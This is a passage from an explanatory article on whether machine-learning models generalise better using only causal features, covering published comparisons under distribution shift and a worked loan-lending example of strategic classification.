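Besides the strict list of causal features, they made a longer list of *arguably causal* features, which includes those whose effect is plausible but uncertain and those that the outcome may also affect. They labeled a feature *anti-causal* if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the outcome. For predicting whether someone votes, 8 of 54 features were on the strict list and 36 were on the longer one. For predicting deaths in the hospital, 5 of 7,491 features were on the strict list and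 1,445 were on the longer one.

In 7 of the 16 tasks, models limited to the strict list often did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy on new groups. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on patients aged 75 or younger and tested on older ones generally did better with every variable than with only direct causes.

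To check whether a few wrong labels could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. ASSISTments, the tutoring task, was the only one in which any of these sets clearly did better than the full set. All the better sets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so in the only exception, removing a cause helped.

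### Three objections to the comparison

One objection is that the strict list leaves out too many real causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compared the three sets of features on eight of the datasets. The figures are average accuracy on new groups:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
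| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The last three methods are designed to cope with differences between groups. With XGBoost, the most accurate method, switching from the strict list to the longer one added 6.8 percentage points, and including all the remaining features added only 0.3 more. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the longer list than with all the features. Most of the advantage of using all the features therefore came from possible causes that the strict list had excluded. This is a good reason not to discard a feature just because its causal status is uncertain, but much weaker evidence for using features that are clearly not causes.

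Another objection is that the data lack some important causes. For example, whether a household receives food stamps depends partly on its state's rules, which may not be in the data. A model that learned how income relates to food stamps in one state can then be wrong in another, even though income is a cause in both. Reddy and colleagues show that a non-causal feature can help in such cases if it carries information about the missing cause. This explains how a cheap correlate can make a model more reliable, although they have only indirect evidence that missing causes are common in these datasets.

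The third objection is that the differences between groups may have been too mild to favor causal features. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an artificial example with a much stronger shift. An object's shape determined the right answer, while its color agreed with the answer in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. The ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods now need to find real datasets where causal features do better. They suggest looking at predictions of hospital deaths before and after a change in the hospital's information system.

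A designer with some data from the new group can test whether a feature is still reliable there. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. The causes of the disease should remain reliable, one symptom may look different, and it is unclear whether another has changed. The designer can train one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the uncertain symptom, then compare them on a few labeled patients from the new population.

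Kostin and colleagues prove, for linear models, that the number of patients needed to compare the models is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large. When the difference is too small to detect with the available data, no method can reliably pick the better model, but choosing the wrong one does less harm.

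### When people can change the other features

Nastl and Hardt compared existing groups, so their results don't cover people who change a feature to get a better decision, which is the subject of *strategic classification*. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) assume that people know the decision rule and change whatever is cheapest, as long as the change costs less than a favorable decision is worth to them.

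They divide the error of a model trained before people respond into three parts. Some error is unavoidable. Some comes from information that the model doesn't have, and a model limited to causal features usually has more of this kind. The third part, *transfer error*, arises because the features no longer mean what they did in the training data. A causal model has none, if it has learned the true relation between the causes and the outcome, while a model with other features can have any amount. In words, the condition is:

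> Drop the other features if faking them would add more error than the information they carry removes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender can see each applicant's income and whether they capitalized their name normally. Income affects repayment, but how they capitalize their name doesn't.

| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 500 | 90% |
| Low income, careful typing | 250 | 70% |
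| Low income, careless typing | 250 | 20% |

If the lender uses only income, it approves the first group and refuses everyone else, because only 45% of people with low incomes would repay. Counting defaults and wrong refusals equally, it makes 275 errors, made up of 50 defaults and 225 wrong refusals. If it also uses typing, it approves the second group too and makes 175 errors, made up of 125 defaults and 50 wrong refusals. Ignoring typing adds 100 errors, as long as nobody responds to the rule.

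Now suppose that careless typists with low incomes learn the rule and start using capital letters. Their chance of repaying stays at 20%.

| Share of careless typists who change | Errors using income alone | Errors using income and typing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 275 | 175 |
| Half | 275 | 250 |
| Two-thirds | 275 | 275 |
| All | 275 | 325 |

The causal model does better only if more than two-thirds of them change. That could happen with capital letters as soon as the rule became known. If the second feature were owning an expensive phone, far fewer people would change it to get a small loan, so the lender should probably keep using it. How hard a feature is to fake matters here as well as whether it is causal, which is why the model in the Kenyan experiment reduced the weight on some phone habits much more than others.

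### When people improve the causal feature

People can also respond by changing a cause, which may help both sides. If 100 typical low-income applicants raised their incomes and then repaid as often as other high-income borrowers, the income rule would make 240 errors instead of 275.

Góis and colleagues prove that a causal rule can even remove every error under certain conditions. Suppose everyone earning €30,000 or more repays, nobody earning under €20,000 does, and in between, repayment depends on savings that the lender can't see. If the lender requires €30,000 and everyone in the middle range can and does raise their income that far, every approved borrower repays and every refused applicant would have defaulted. The rule still works if people are willing to make more effort than the lender expected. In simulations, the best rule gave less and less weight to the non-causal feature, and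 eventually none, as people became willing to make more effort to change.

A stricter rule can hurt applicants in the short term because fewer of them get a loan or because they have to do more to qualify. It can still benefit them in the long term if it keeps them from taking loans they would fail to repay. In the model of Góis and colleagues, this benefit depends on how much a default costs the borrower.

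The zero-error result requires that everyone in the uncertain range can afford to improve, which is a strong assumption about people with low incomes. It also requires that the lender knows which features are causes. The experiments used simulated people, some with real data for one feature, so they confirm the theory but don't show how often real borrowers would meet its conditions.
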